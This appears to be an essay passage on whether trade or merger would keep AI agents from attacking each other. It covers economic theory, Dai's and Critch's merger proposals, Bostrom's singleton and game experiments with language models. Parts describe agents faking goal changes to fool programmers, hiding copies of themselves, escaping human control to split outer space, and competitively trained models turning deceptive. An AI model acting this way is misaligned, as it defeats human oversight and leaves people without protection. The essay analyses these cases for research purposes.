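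Trade would sometimes give an agent the same kind of reason to become honest. Suppose a supplier has to deliver goods that a buyer values at 10 before the buyer pays 6 for them, and the two will never meet again. A calculating buyer would keep the 6, so the supplier doesn't deliver. If the buyer changes itself so that breaking a promise bothers it more than losing 6, and the supplier can check this, the sale goes ahead and the buyer gains 4. Commerce then improves the agent's character, much as Ricard claimed, although the agent calculates first and changes afterwards.

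But an agent could use the same ability to become more threatening. An agent gains by becoming trustworthy if it is surrounded by possible partners, and by becoming vengeful if it is surrounded by thieves. Miller and colleagues expect the most powerful agent in its environment to have no such reason to change, because it doesn't need to worry about how others treat it. They think that where there are a few powerful agents, each might change somewhat, while agents in a fiercely competitive world of equals might give up nearly all their original goals for ones that help them survive. In their story, the surviving agents each end up caring a little about the others' goals.

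The proposal's weak point is that others have to see the change. An agent that could fake it would get the same trust and keep its old goals. The AI in the story considers faking it and decides that its programmers would probably catch the deception, but a more capable agent, or one with a less careful audience, could decide to fake it. Agents that can't inspect one another would therefore have little reason to make a real change.

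### Whether trading would change a trained system

Daily buying and selling was supposed to make people gentler. An AI model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so even many honest sales would not change them. The agent could keep notes about its customers and treat them differently, but its underlying preferences would change only if its developers, or the agent itself, trained it further on the results. The effect would then depend on what that training rewarded.

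Markets seem to go together with fairness in people. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues had members of fifteen small-scale societies play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. A pure calculator would accept any positive offer, so another calculator would offer almost nothing. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money to more than half, and societies in which people bought and sold more tended to make more equal offers. This is a correlation among a small number of societies. Trade may have taught people to be fair with strangers, or fair-minded groups may have found it easier to trade.

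Hirschman's 1982 essay contrasts the doux commerce thesis with the opposite view, which he called the self-destruction thesis. The economist Fred Hirsch gave this view its best-known recent form in 1976. Hirsch argued that markets need truthfulness, trust and restraint inherited from older societies and religion, and that people use up this inheritance without replacing it as they grow used to pursuing their own advantage. Game theory made the idea more plausible, since in some situations strictly self-interested players all end up worse off than players who follow a norm of cooperation.

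Hirschman was struck that the two schools had hardly ever answered each other. He thought both were probably right, just as a firm can have income and expenses at the same time. Trading builds trust and empathy, and it also spreads the habit of calculating into the rest of life. Whether a society gains or loses on balance depends on its circumstances.

One of those circumstances is how closely traders deal with one another. Hirschman pointed out that in the perfectly competitive market of economic theory, anonymous buyers and sellers accept the going price and never need to meet again. They form ties only where the market falls short of that ideal and traders have to negotiate, tolerate one another's mistakes and deal with one another again. AI agents may trade in something closer to the ideal market. An agent that can compare ten thousand sellers in a second and switch at once has little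 need to get along with any of them. It would form closer ties with a supplier of chips or electricity that it depended on for many years.

Language models also start with an inheritance, because they learn from human writing and developers then train them to be honest and helpful. Competition can wear some of this away. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained small language models to win over simulated audiences. When the models learned to write sales pitches that sold 6.3 per cent more, their deceptive marketing rose by 14 per cent. In simulated elections, a 4.9 per cent gain in votes came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation. Both increases in deception occurred despite instructions to stay truthful.

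These experiments test competition for an audience, not trade between agents that need each other, and the simulated audiences could not punish a lie they later discovered. Training with repeat customers might instead make a model more honest. Suppose a deceptive pitch earns 6 more than an honest one, but a customer who discovers the deception takes away future business worth 40. Training on profit would then favour honesty only if customers discovered more than 15 per cent of the deceptions. Ricard's merchants lived among people who gossiped about them for years, so their chance of exposure was probably higher.

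The early admirers of commerce took people's passions as given and hoped that trade would control them, but AI developers can train an agent's preferences directly. If A and B each counted half of the other's payoff as a gain, *s* would be minus a half, and the bargaining range without trade would run from 45 to 75. Two selfish agents would have the same range if trade were worth 10 to each of them. But if only A had this concern, the range would run from 45 to 65, and its middle would fall from 60 to 55. A developer who made its agent kinder would therefore tend to get worse deals from selfish rivals, unless the rivals' developers did the same.

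## Merger as an alternative to trade

Two agents that each cared as much about the other's payoff as about their own would rank every outcome the same way, so they would have nothing to fight over. They could reach this state by changing their goals, or they could merge into one agent that pursues an agreed combination of what both wanted. Human firms also merge, and the usual explanation starts from the same dependence that is supposed to keep trading partners peaceful.

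### Why firms merge

Ronald Coase (1991), in *The Institutional Structure of Production*, recalled a puzzle from his student days around 1931. His teacher said that prices coordinate an economy without anyone planning it, yet firms employed managers to coordinate work. Western economists said that Russia could not run its economy as one big factory, yet some Western factories were extremely large. Coase's answer was that using the market takes resources, because someone has to find out prices, negotiate, draw up contracts, inspect goods and settle disputes. A firm takes over a task when it can coordinate the work with fewer resources than the market or another firm would need.

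Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, explained which tasks are better done within one firm than bought on the market. A buyer of ordinary goods can switch sellers, so the market works well. It works less well when a task requires an investment that loses much of its value outside one relationship. Suppose a supplier spends 100 on a machine that makes parts for a single buyer, who values the parts at 150 and promises to pay 120. Anywhere else the machine would earn only 30. Once the supplier has built it, the buyer can use a gap in the contract to offer only 40, and the supplier will accept because 40 is more than 30. A supplier that foresees this won't build the machine, and the two lose a joint gain of 50. If the buyer owns the machine, there is no separate supplier to underpay, so the machine gets built.

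A buyer that has designed its product around a supplier's parts depends on the supplier, just as the supplier depends on the buyer. This mutual dependence discourages them from fighting, but it also gives each an opportunity to extort money from the other. Common ownership removes the extortion by combining the two partners into one firm.

Williamson argues that nobody can enforce an owner's promise to let each part of a merged firm run as before and step in only when that helps. If such a promise could be enforced, it would seem that one firm should own everything. But the owner keeps the accounts and can shift profits to itself. The managers of the acquired part no longer own their machines, so they take less care of them, and the damage shows up late and is hard to prove. Only an arbiter who knew everything and worked for nothing could hold both sides to the bargain. Economists call the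 losses an owner bears because the people acting for it have their own aims agency costs.

### Pooling coal and steel

Rivals can also merge only the part of their economies that they would need for a war. In the *Schuman Declaration May 1950*, five years after the Second World War, French foreign minister Robert Schuman proposed that a common High Authority run French and German coal and steel production, with its decisions binding both governments. He said war between them would become "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible".

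The Schuman Plan addressed several problems that trade alone leaves unsolved. French and German buyers would get coal and steel on identical terms, so neither country would have to fear the kind of cut-off that Copeland thought drove states to war. The governments would have equal representation and choose the chairman together. While they negotiated the details, an agreed arbitrator would settle any deadlock. The plan left open who would own the mines and mills, so it did not require the kind of takeover that weakens managers' incentives.

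Six countries formed the community, and France and Germany have not fought since. The pooling can explain only part of this peace, because both countries also feared the Soviet Union and relied on American protection. West Germany also did not bargain as an equal, since the Declaration kept in force the obligations that the victors had imposed on it.

### A successor that both sides design

In *trade or merge?* (2008), the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that AI agents would face the same choice as firms, between trading and merging, and might find merging much more attractive. He suggested that two agents could build a third whose goal is a weighted average of theirs, then hand it everything they own and know. Merged companies have agency costs for as long as they last, but the two agents would only have to check their successor once, while building it. Dai thought this much easier than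 proving what software an existing agent runs.

The successor would try to make

*wA* + (1 − *w*)*B*

as large as possible, where *A* and *B* measure how well an outcome satisfies each original agent, and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose it has 100 units of resources, and each agent's satisfaction is the square root of the units that serve its goal, so each extra unit matters a little less. If *w* is 0.5, the successor spends 50 on each goal. If *w* is 0.55, it spends about 60 on A's. The agents haggle over *w* once and never again.

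Agents that merge stop arming against each other. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model of a contest between two identical agents, each puts half its resources into weapons, so a merger would double what the pair could spend on their goals. Agents that run similar software have little to sell each other, so this saving could be worth far more to them than trade. Dai concluded that any society of AI agents might voluntarily merge into a singleton, with no rival left to oppose it.

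### Goals that do not add up

Dai soon described a difficulty with merging in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). He imagined one agent that wants to turn at least 60 per cent of the universe into paperclips and another that wants to turn at least 60 per cent into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or convert half the universe each.

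Having the successor maximize a weighted average of the two agents' utilities doesn't make the merger acceptable to both. Suppose the successor could pursue either the paperclip target, with a 0.90 probability of success, or the staple target, with a 0.88 probability. With equal weights it makes only paperclips, so the staple agent would get nothing and refuses to merge. If the weight on staples rises to 0.51, the successor makes only staples and the paperclip agent refuses.

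Both agents would accept a fair coin toss, which gives them a 45 and a 44 per cent chance of success, over a war that leaves each with, say, 30 per cent. But a successor that maximises a weighted average has no reason to prefer a coin toss, because a mixture of two options can't score higher than the better of them. The problem also arises when goals aren't all-or-nothing. If satisfaction in the square-root example rose in proportion to resources instead, a successor with a *w* of 0.51 would spend all 100 units on A's goal.

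Dai took this as a sign that standard decision theory, devised for individuals, may not suit agents that represent groups. A less drastic solution is to toss the coin once, before the successor does anything else, and let the result fix its goal permanently. This also answers Clifton's objection that the loser of a lottery can still fight, because the loser here has already handed over everything it would have fought with.

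### Agents that disagree about the facts

Dai's other example is about beliefs. Two agents find a safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it costs $1. Each agent values the contents at 3 and the best other use of its dollar at 2. Each is 90 per cent sure that it knows the code, but they have different codes in mind. Alone, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its code, so both try. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each code a 45 per cent chance, expect only 1.35 from an attempt, and try neither. Each agent thinks it would do better alone, so they don't merge.

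*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) works out how a machine must behave to serve two owners who disagree about the facts. It assumes that the owners want a Pareto optimal policy, meaning one that nobody can improve for one owner without making it worse for the other. It proves that the machine must then judge how well an action serves each owner by that owner's own beliefs.

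Critch also proved that the machine must update the weights. Each time it observes something, it must multiply each owner's weight by the probability that owner had assigned to the observation, so owners who predict better gain influence.

Critch illustrated his rule with a robot that Alice and Bob own together. The robot will find a cake and either split it or give all of it to one of them. Each of them values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look reddish to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look greenish. With equal, fixed weights, the robot always splits the cake, and each owner gets 20. Under Critch's rule, a reddish cake multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, and splitting it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20, so she gets all of it. If the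 cake looks greenish, Bob gets all of it. Before the robot finds the cake, each of them expects 27.

Under this rule, merged agents would in effect be betting their influence over everything the successor does. If A's beliefs gave every observation twice the probability that B's did, ten observations would shift the weights on their goals from equal to 1,024 to 1 in A's favor. B would have agreed to this because it expected its own beliefs to predict better, but its goals would have almost no weight.

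How often this would happen depends on how persistently capable agents disagree. Critch assumes that each owner knows what the other believes and still doesn't change its mind. Two agents that respected each other's reasoning would probably both become less sure of their codes once they learned that they disagreed. If they came to hold the same beliefs, the weights would stay fixed, and Dai's simple average and a coin toss would be enough.

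### Whether agents could carry out a merger

Adding up two agents' goals to give to a successor assumes that each agent's goals exist as a formula. Today's AI systems contain no such formula. Whatever goals they have are spread across billions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret, so two systems could not add up their goals any more than two people could. Critch lists learning each owner's goals and beliefs among the problems he leaves open. Agents without explicit goals could still train a successor together, for instance by having copies of both grade its behaviour. But training can produce preferences that nobody intended, so the successor might serve neither agent.

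Merging into a bad successor would be much worse for an agent than making a bad trade. An agent can stop trading with a partner that disappoints it, but after a merger the successor owns everything. Suppose a merger would make an agent 10 per cent better off if it worked, and leave it with nothing if the successor turned out badly. The agent should then merge only if it thinks the chance of a bad successor is below about 9 per cent. If the merger would make it 50 per cent better off, it could accept a chance of up to a third.

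Checking the successor also doesn't show whether the original agents have handed over everything they own. Suppose a merger makes every unit of resources 10 per cent more productive and the successor serves both agents equally. A unit handed over then brings its owner half of 1.1, or 0.55, while a hidden unit is still worth 1, so each agent hides whatever it can. The agents could fix this by sharing the result in proportion to what each contributed, which would bring each owner the full 1.1 per unit. But an agent might still hide a spare copy of itself that had its old goals and knew of a flaw in the successor's defences, since that copy might one day take everything back. Such files are also easier to hide than physical assets like power plants.

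Bargaining over the weights starts from what each side would get without a deal, so an agent can gain by making that outcome worse for the other side. In the earlier dispute over a prize of 100, both sides preferred peace if A got between 55 and 65. Suppose B builds a weapon whose only effect is to raise A's losses from a war from 5 to 25. A would now accept as little as 35, and the middle of the range falls from 60 to 50. If they settle at the middle, B gains 10 without using the weapon. Because the weights are permanent, agents that expected to merge might arm heavily just beforehand. Critch notes that an owner may also exaggerate how well it would do without a deal. Conditional disclosure could expose such a bluff, but if a weapon is real, disclosure would only confirm that it exists.

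Dai pointed to a problem with the last merger. Agents that can't hand everything to a successor could instead rewrite themselves to share one goal, with a trusted third party checking that both had done so. When only two blocs remain, there is no third party. If one bloc rewrites itself first, the other can keep its old goals and still get help from a former rival that now cares about it. Dai therefore thought that the merging might stop short of a singleton. Stopping at two equal blocs would be dangerous, since Garfinkel and Syropoulos found that rivals of equal size have the most to gain by eliminating each other.

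Rival AI systems could build a new system to enforce agreements between them. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, two AI systems that have escaped human control begin with something like a corporate merger, mixing hundreds of thousands of their copies throughout the operations of one Chinese company. Neither can seize power alone, so each has reason to keep cooperating. Later they confront an American system that may soon become strong enough to defeat them both. Mutual dependence can't sustain a deal with that system, so the three design a new system, Consensus-1, to enforce a division of outer space among them.

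Even in the fictional scenario, the merger is slow and disruptive. The systems expect manufacturers to need nearly a year to make enough chips that can run only Consensus-1, and for the first few months governments shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The American system gets only a quarter of space, though its side would probably win a war, because it is the only one of the three that cares about the destruction. The scenario's author tried other endings, ran into problems with them, and couldn't tell whether this reflected something real or a lack of imagination. The scenario is evidence of what some forecasters find plausible, and it illustrates how long the dangerous period between dependence and a reliable enforcer might last.

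### Those left outside

When two agents merge, they can no longer attack each other, so trade is not needed to keep peace between them. But every other agent then faces a larger neighbour that depends less on trade. Suppose three equal agents each spend 80 per cent of their income on their own products and 10 per cent on each of the others', with a trade elasticity of 4. Each would lose 5.4 per cent of its income without trade. If two of them merge, the new agent spends 90 per cent of its income on its own products and would lose only 2.6 per cent if it stopped trading with the third. The third would still lose 5.4 per cent, so their dependence is now asymmetric, and the third has one outside supplier instead of two.

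The outsider is also weaker in a fight. It would have won half the time against either agent alone, but the contest formula gives it a 33 per cent chance against the two combined if decisiveness is 1, and an 11 per cent chance if decisiveness is 3. The fall of 39 points in the second case is more than enough, by Powell's condition, to make a preventive attack worthwhile when war destroys a fifth of the prize, provided the outsider could fight one partner before the other came to help. Agents planning a merger would therefore have reason to keep it secret, to complete it quickly, or to invite the outsider in, although the last agent to join would have the least bargaining power.

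People would also be outsiders to a merger. The economist Robin Hanson had compared living among far more capable robots to retiring in a foreign country. He argued that people would be safe as long as the robots were law-abiding, and he hoped the robots would use the same law with people as among themselves. Dai replied in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) that agents that can merge won't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so no powerful agent would have a stake in the rules that protect people's property. He added that an agent that lets people shut it down or change it could probably not merge with one that doesn't. The agents that people control best might therefore be left out, and might lose to the others.

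Both points depend on merging being easy, which is doubtful for now because of verification problems. If agents have to rely on laws and contracts for a long time before they can merge, people could benefit from those laws during that time.

A merger of everyone need not end all variety. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise went unnoticed while many independent agents pursued their own goals. Those agents could still trade, but the enforced rules, a stronger restraint than trade, would keep the peace among them, much as coercive laws would for Kant's race of devils.

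Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, since people have moved from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nations. He saw a strong case for one because it could end arms races, which waste resources even without war. His main worry was that "all the eggs are in one basket". When a single state goes bad, other states may overtake or invade it, and its people may emigrate or see from neighbouring countries that life could be different. None of this can correct a bad singleton, which might also last forever. In Montesquieu's account, merchants restrained their kings because they could send their wealth abroad, but under a singleton they would have nowhere outside its control to send it.

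### Agreement and absorption

In a forced absorption, the stronger agent takes the weaker one's resources and gives the weaker one's goals no weight. The conquest of Mexico imagined in *AGI and war* is an example. An agreed merger is supposed to leave both sides better off than they would otherwise have been, and sometimes it would. In the running example, attacking was worth 62 to the stronger agent and trading 40. The weaker agent would win a fight one time in ten and would then keep four fifths of its assets, so fighting was worth at most 8 to it. Suppose the two merge, and the successor devotes 70 of the weaker agent's 100 to the stronger agent's goals and 30 to the weaker agent's. Both do better than they would by fighting. The payment of 23 failed because the stronger agent could take it and attack anyway, but after a merger there is no separate agent that could attack.

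The victim is much worse off when an attack takes few resources. If the stronger agent could break in using resources worth 1 and leave everything intact, attacking would be worth 89 to it, and the victim could expect to keep 10. A merger would then have to give the stronger agent between 89 and 90. The victim's goals would get little more than a tenth of what it had owned, and it would agree only because being attacked would be slightly worse.

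A better test is whether the weaker side could have refused and kept what it had. The AI Futures Project's scenario contains an example of each. One American AI company agrees to join a rival, and its shareholders get 40 per cent of the combined firm. Another loses most of its computing power to the same rival when the president uses emergency powers to force a sale.

Agents are most likely to pass this test if they settle the weights before any of them is far ahead. Bostrom similarly argues that a singleton created in advance could share the benefits more equally than one that grew out of one party's technological lead. If two agents each had an even chance of getting ahead, and valued each extra unit of resources less than the last, both could prefer equal weights to a gamble on winning everything. An agent that knew it would win would not have this reason to agree.

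## What present AI agents do when they can trade or attack

No present AI system can conquer a rival or merge with one, but researchers have put language models into small games in which they can attack, steal, share or trade. These games offer the most direct evidence on how AI agents behave when they could take something instead of buying it. They are a limited test of the case for commerce, because the game with the clearest choice between war and peace has no trade, and the game with both robbery and trade gives agents little to gain by trading.

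### War between agents with nothing to trade

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had copies of the same language model play a simple security game against each other. In each period, every agent either attacked or did nothing, and any attack ended the game. The prompt ranked the outcomes from best to worst without giving them numerical values: attacking a passive rival, peace, both sides attacking, and being attacked while passive. Games lasted at most ten periods, but the agents did not know how many there would be.

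Chupilkin also ran versions with three agents, with a known end after ten periods, and with public messages between the agents. Each of four models played each version 20 times, for a total of 320 games. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in war.

| Model | Basic game | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
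| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All four | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |

War is more common with three agents partly because there is one more agent that might attack. If each copy of GPT-5 Mini attacked half the time, independently of the others, two copies would fight in 75 per cent of games, as they did, and three would fight in 87.5 per cent. The same calculation for all four models predicts war in about 71 per cent of three-agent games. The actual rate was about ten points higher, which suggests that agents also became more willing to attack. Sonnet, which never fought in the basic game, fought in 30 per cent of the games with three agents.

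Agents that were told when the game would end always went to war, although the actual maximum was ten periods in every version. Three quarters of these wars began in the first period. Several models reasoned backwards, as the theory of repeated bargaining predicts. No agent has a reason to hold back in the last period, so none has a reason to hold back in the period before it, and so on.

Messages reduced war even though they were not binding. One GPT-5 agent proposed that each side announce any attack a round in advance, which would have removed the fear of surprise. Games in which both sides attacked fell from 27 to 7 out of 80, but games in which one side attacked a passive rival went from 25 to 27. The messages seem to have reassured agents that would otherwise have attacked out of fear, without restraining those that meant to attack anyway. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction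 in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that non-binding messages had a steadying effect, and in one version of its prompt each agent represents a nation.

The differences between models may be partly due to Chupilkin's prompt, which doesn't specify whether payoffs add up over the periods. If they do, a long peace can be worth more than one successful attack, but if only the final outcome counts, attacking is better whatever the rival does. GPT-5 wrote that attacking guaranteed it would avoid the worst payoff, whereas Sonnet wrote about an "ongoing stream" of second-best outcomes, so the two models may have interpreted the payoffs differently.

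### Robbery and trade under one protector

In *Artificial Leviathan*, Gordon Dai and colleagues (2024) let nine agents choose each day whether to farm, trade, rob or donate. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old. Each began with 2 units of food and 10 of land, and ate one unit of food a day. The victim of a robbery could fight back or concede. If it conceded, the robber became its permanent superior and was supposed to protect it from the other agents.

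A revised version of the paper pools 85 runs. Robberies made up 39.1 per cent of the agents' actions before all of them had submitted to a single superior, and 3.7 per cent afterwards. Farming rose from 47.7 to 73.7 per cent, offers to trade rose from 13.2 to 22.8 per cent, and no agent donated anything in either period.

Protection ended the robbery, and trade played little part. Completed trades were only 4.4 per cent of actions before the change and 6.8 per cent after it, and agents accepted about a third of offers in both periods. The rules in the prompt also contributed. Independent agents could rob superiors and one another but not subordinates, so every agent that submitted stopped being a target for them. Subordinates couldn't resist a robbery by their superior, which partly explains why resisted robberies fell from 31.2 to 1 per cent of actions. The outcome is closer to Kant's race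 of devils under coercive laws than to his spirit of commerce.

The agents also had little to lose by not trading. A day's farming yielded an agent's land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. These terms were the same for everyone, so no agent had the comparative advantage mentioned in the prompt. Agents did not need to rob to survive either, since a day's farming on 10 units of land produced, on average, enough food for five days. The prompt still encouraged robbery, with statements that ethical considerations did not restrain the agents, that robbery would often bring more food and a higher social position, and that farming would not raise their position. The high initial rate of robbery is therefore poor evidence of what the model would have done without this encouragement.

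*AI Agent Economics* (2026) examines what a simulated world must contain before agents form economic relations. Each world lasted 25 days, with three tasks a day. Without production, the agents talked and managed public provision together but made no substantive transfers to each other. Where economic relations did form, they followed the rights and constraints that the environment enforced. The paper also warns that agents may describe loans that never change anyone's balance, so an experimenter has to count actual transfers.

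### Scarcity, abundance and sabotage

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) adapted Sugarscape, an older simulation in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no new source of energy. Staying still used 1 unit per step and moving used 2. An agent could share its energy, or kill the other and take its energy.

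GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. A successful attack could only delay the attacker's death by about 20 steps. Sharing couldn't produce new energy either, so the test shows how a model divides a fixed stock and doesn't involve commerce.

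Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence telling each agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent. They took the drop in GPT-4o's rate as a sign that its earlier aggression reflected a real survival instinct. The evidence is thin. They don't give the number of trials, but every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six per condition. GPT-4o would then have attacked five times out of six without the sentence and once out of six with it. If the sentence made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in twelve.

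In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world where AI agents can leave written artifacts for one another, aggression was most common when resources were abundant. Some agents repeatedly targeted others that entered territory they were defending. This is weak evidence against the hope that agents with plenty would leave their neighbours alone.

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026) tested five small open models that used energy for every token, or fragment of text, they generated and gained energy by answering exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units. A model that ran out stopped working unless another donated energy to it. These donations were not trade, because the donor got nothing in return. Each setting ran five times for 30 rounds, with a different random draw of questions each time. When the models were prompted to maximise their own energy, none of them donated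 anything in the basic setting. When they were prompted to maximise the group's total, one model used 29 per cent of its actions for donations and ran out of energy in two of the five runs.

One variant let a model spend 10 units to make a question worthless to anyone who answered it. Only one of the five models did so. It did this four times, always when the models were competing. But sabotage brought the saboteur no energy, so a selfish agent had little reason to choose it. Its rarity is mild evidence that these models lacked spite, one of the conflict-prone preferences that Clifton worries about, but doesn't show whether they would have stolen energy if they could. When competing, the models more often recommended the same question to several rivals, who would then have had to split the reward.

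### Whether economic loss deters a model from war

The closest test of the opportunity cost of war is *The Prompt War* (2025), in which Chupilkin asked GPT-4o mini to act as the leader of a nuclear-armed country and score, from 0 to 100, whether to invade another. The prompt varied seven conditions in each of five scenarios, and the model answered every combination 100 times, for 64,000 answers. The score was 6.5 points lower when the expected economic loss was at least 5 per cent of GDP than when it was at most 2 per cent, and 22.9 points higher when the chance of a quick victory was at least 70 per cent than when it was at most 30 per cent.

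Chupilkin concludes that costs matter less to the model than victory and public support. But the experiment raises the loss by only about 3 per cent of GDP, while it raises the chance of winning by 40 percentage points. If the score moved in proportion to the loss, an extra loss of about 10 per cent of GDP would cancel out the better odds. The threat of economic loss also had more effect when the model was otherwise inclined to invade, lowering the score by 9.7 points when victory was likely and by only 3.3 when it wasn't, though low scores leave less room to fall.

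Economic loss therefore deterred this model somewhat, but the result may not hold for others. When Chupilkin repeated one scenario with four other models, the loss lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 7.1 points and had no clear effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash. All of these models are now old. The prompt also described a general economic shock and didn't mention trade with the country under attack, so the experiment shows how models respond to economic loss from war, not to dependence on the enemy.

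### How far the rules and wording decide the result

Even when agents want to trade, the rules of the market affect how much they gain. In *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026), four buyers and four sellers traded under five sets of rules, with the same private values and costs each time. Their maximum total gain was 120 per period. Agents from four model families achieved 88.6 per cent of this when a central system collected sealed bids and matched them, but only 56.4 per cent when random pairs bargained.

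This affects how well trade can restrain a war. In the earlier dispute over a prize of 100, trade worth 10 to each side widened the bargaining range from 10 points to 30. If the agents achieved only 56.4 per cent of those gains, the range would be about 21 points. The division of the gains also depended on the market's rules, with buyers receiving 83.7 per cent when sellers posted prices and 14.3 per cent when buyers did. If Hirschman is right that a party depends on trade to the extent that it gains from it, changing the rules could reverse which side depends more on the trade without changing what anyone produces.

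Wording can also affect what models choose. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave five models choices between options of equal expected value, describing each choice either as a chance to gain or as a threat of loss. In a border dispute, the models matched the rival's move, which was riskier than negotiating, 74.8 per cent of the time when they faced a loss and 32.5 per cent when they could gain. In a dispute over a trade route, they mostly negotiated under either description, 88 per cent of the time when they faced a loss and 82.1 per cent when they could gain. The effect disappeared when Payne gave two of the models the same choices in purely mathematical form. A test of Copeland's theory that expected losses of trade lead to war would have to allow for the effect of wording, because a model might react to the word "loss" more than to the trade.

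*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated the dispute over Greenland and found that wording that primed models for coercion raised the rate of escalation from 10.7 to 28.6 per cent. Models also gave inconsistent answers in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), in which Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues put each prompt to eight models five times, changing only the order of the answer options. All five answers agreed on just 43 per cent of the prompts about escalation.

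The percentages in all these games are therefore a poor guide to how often AI agents would fight. The direction of a change is more reliable when it appears in several models. In Chupilkin's security game, for example, all four models went to war more often when the game had a known end, and none went to war more often when messages were allowed. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes economic and strategic simulations as still small and constrained, often with only two agents and a fixed way of interacting. *TradeWar* (2026), a test of trade negotiation between agents, likewise describes its scope as "non-predictive".

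### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary how much AI agents depend on each other. Chupilkin suggests that similar games could explore economic interdependence, and the security game would need only a few changes to do so. Suppose two agents each earn 5 in every peaceful period, and the game continues after each period with probability 0.8, so a peaceful game lasts five periods on average. An agent that attacks a passive rival gets 30 and leaves the rival with nothing. If both attack, each gets 10. Any attack ends the game.

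Without trade, lasting peace is worth 25 to each agent, so attacking is better whatever the rival does. If trade adds 3 per period for each agent, lasting peace is worth 40, and an agent does better not to attack if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If trade restrains present models, war should be rarer in the version with trade.

The experiment would also need a version in which each agent earns the extra 3 by itself and keeps earning it after an attack. Peace would still be worth 40, but a successful attack would be worth 45. If war fell as much in this version as in the version with trade, the cause would be higher income, not dependence.

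To test unequal dependence, the experimenter could keep the total gain from trade at 6 per period but give 0.5 to agent A and 5.5 to agent B. Peace would then be worth 52.5 to B but only 27.5 to A, so A would do better by attacking. If the agents could also make payments, B could give A 2 per period, which would make peace worth 37.5 to A and 42.5 to B. The experimenter could then see whether the less dependent agent attacks and whether the more dependent one pays to prevent an attack.

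Finally, the experimenter could announce at the start that trade will stop after the second period. Peace would again be worth less than an attack from the third period on, so an agent that looked ahead would attack immediately, while trade continued. Present models may well look this far ahead, since many attacked in the first period when they knew when the game would end. Because wording alone can raise escalation, other games should include an equally long announcement that doesn't affect the payoffs, such as a new name for the currency.

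Each version should appear in several wordings, including one with numbers only, and different models should play each other as well as copies of themselves. An experimenter would need about 170 games of each version, a little over twice as many as Chupilkin ran, to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the rate of war from 65 to 50 per cent.
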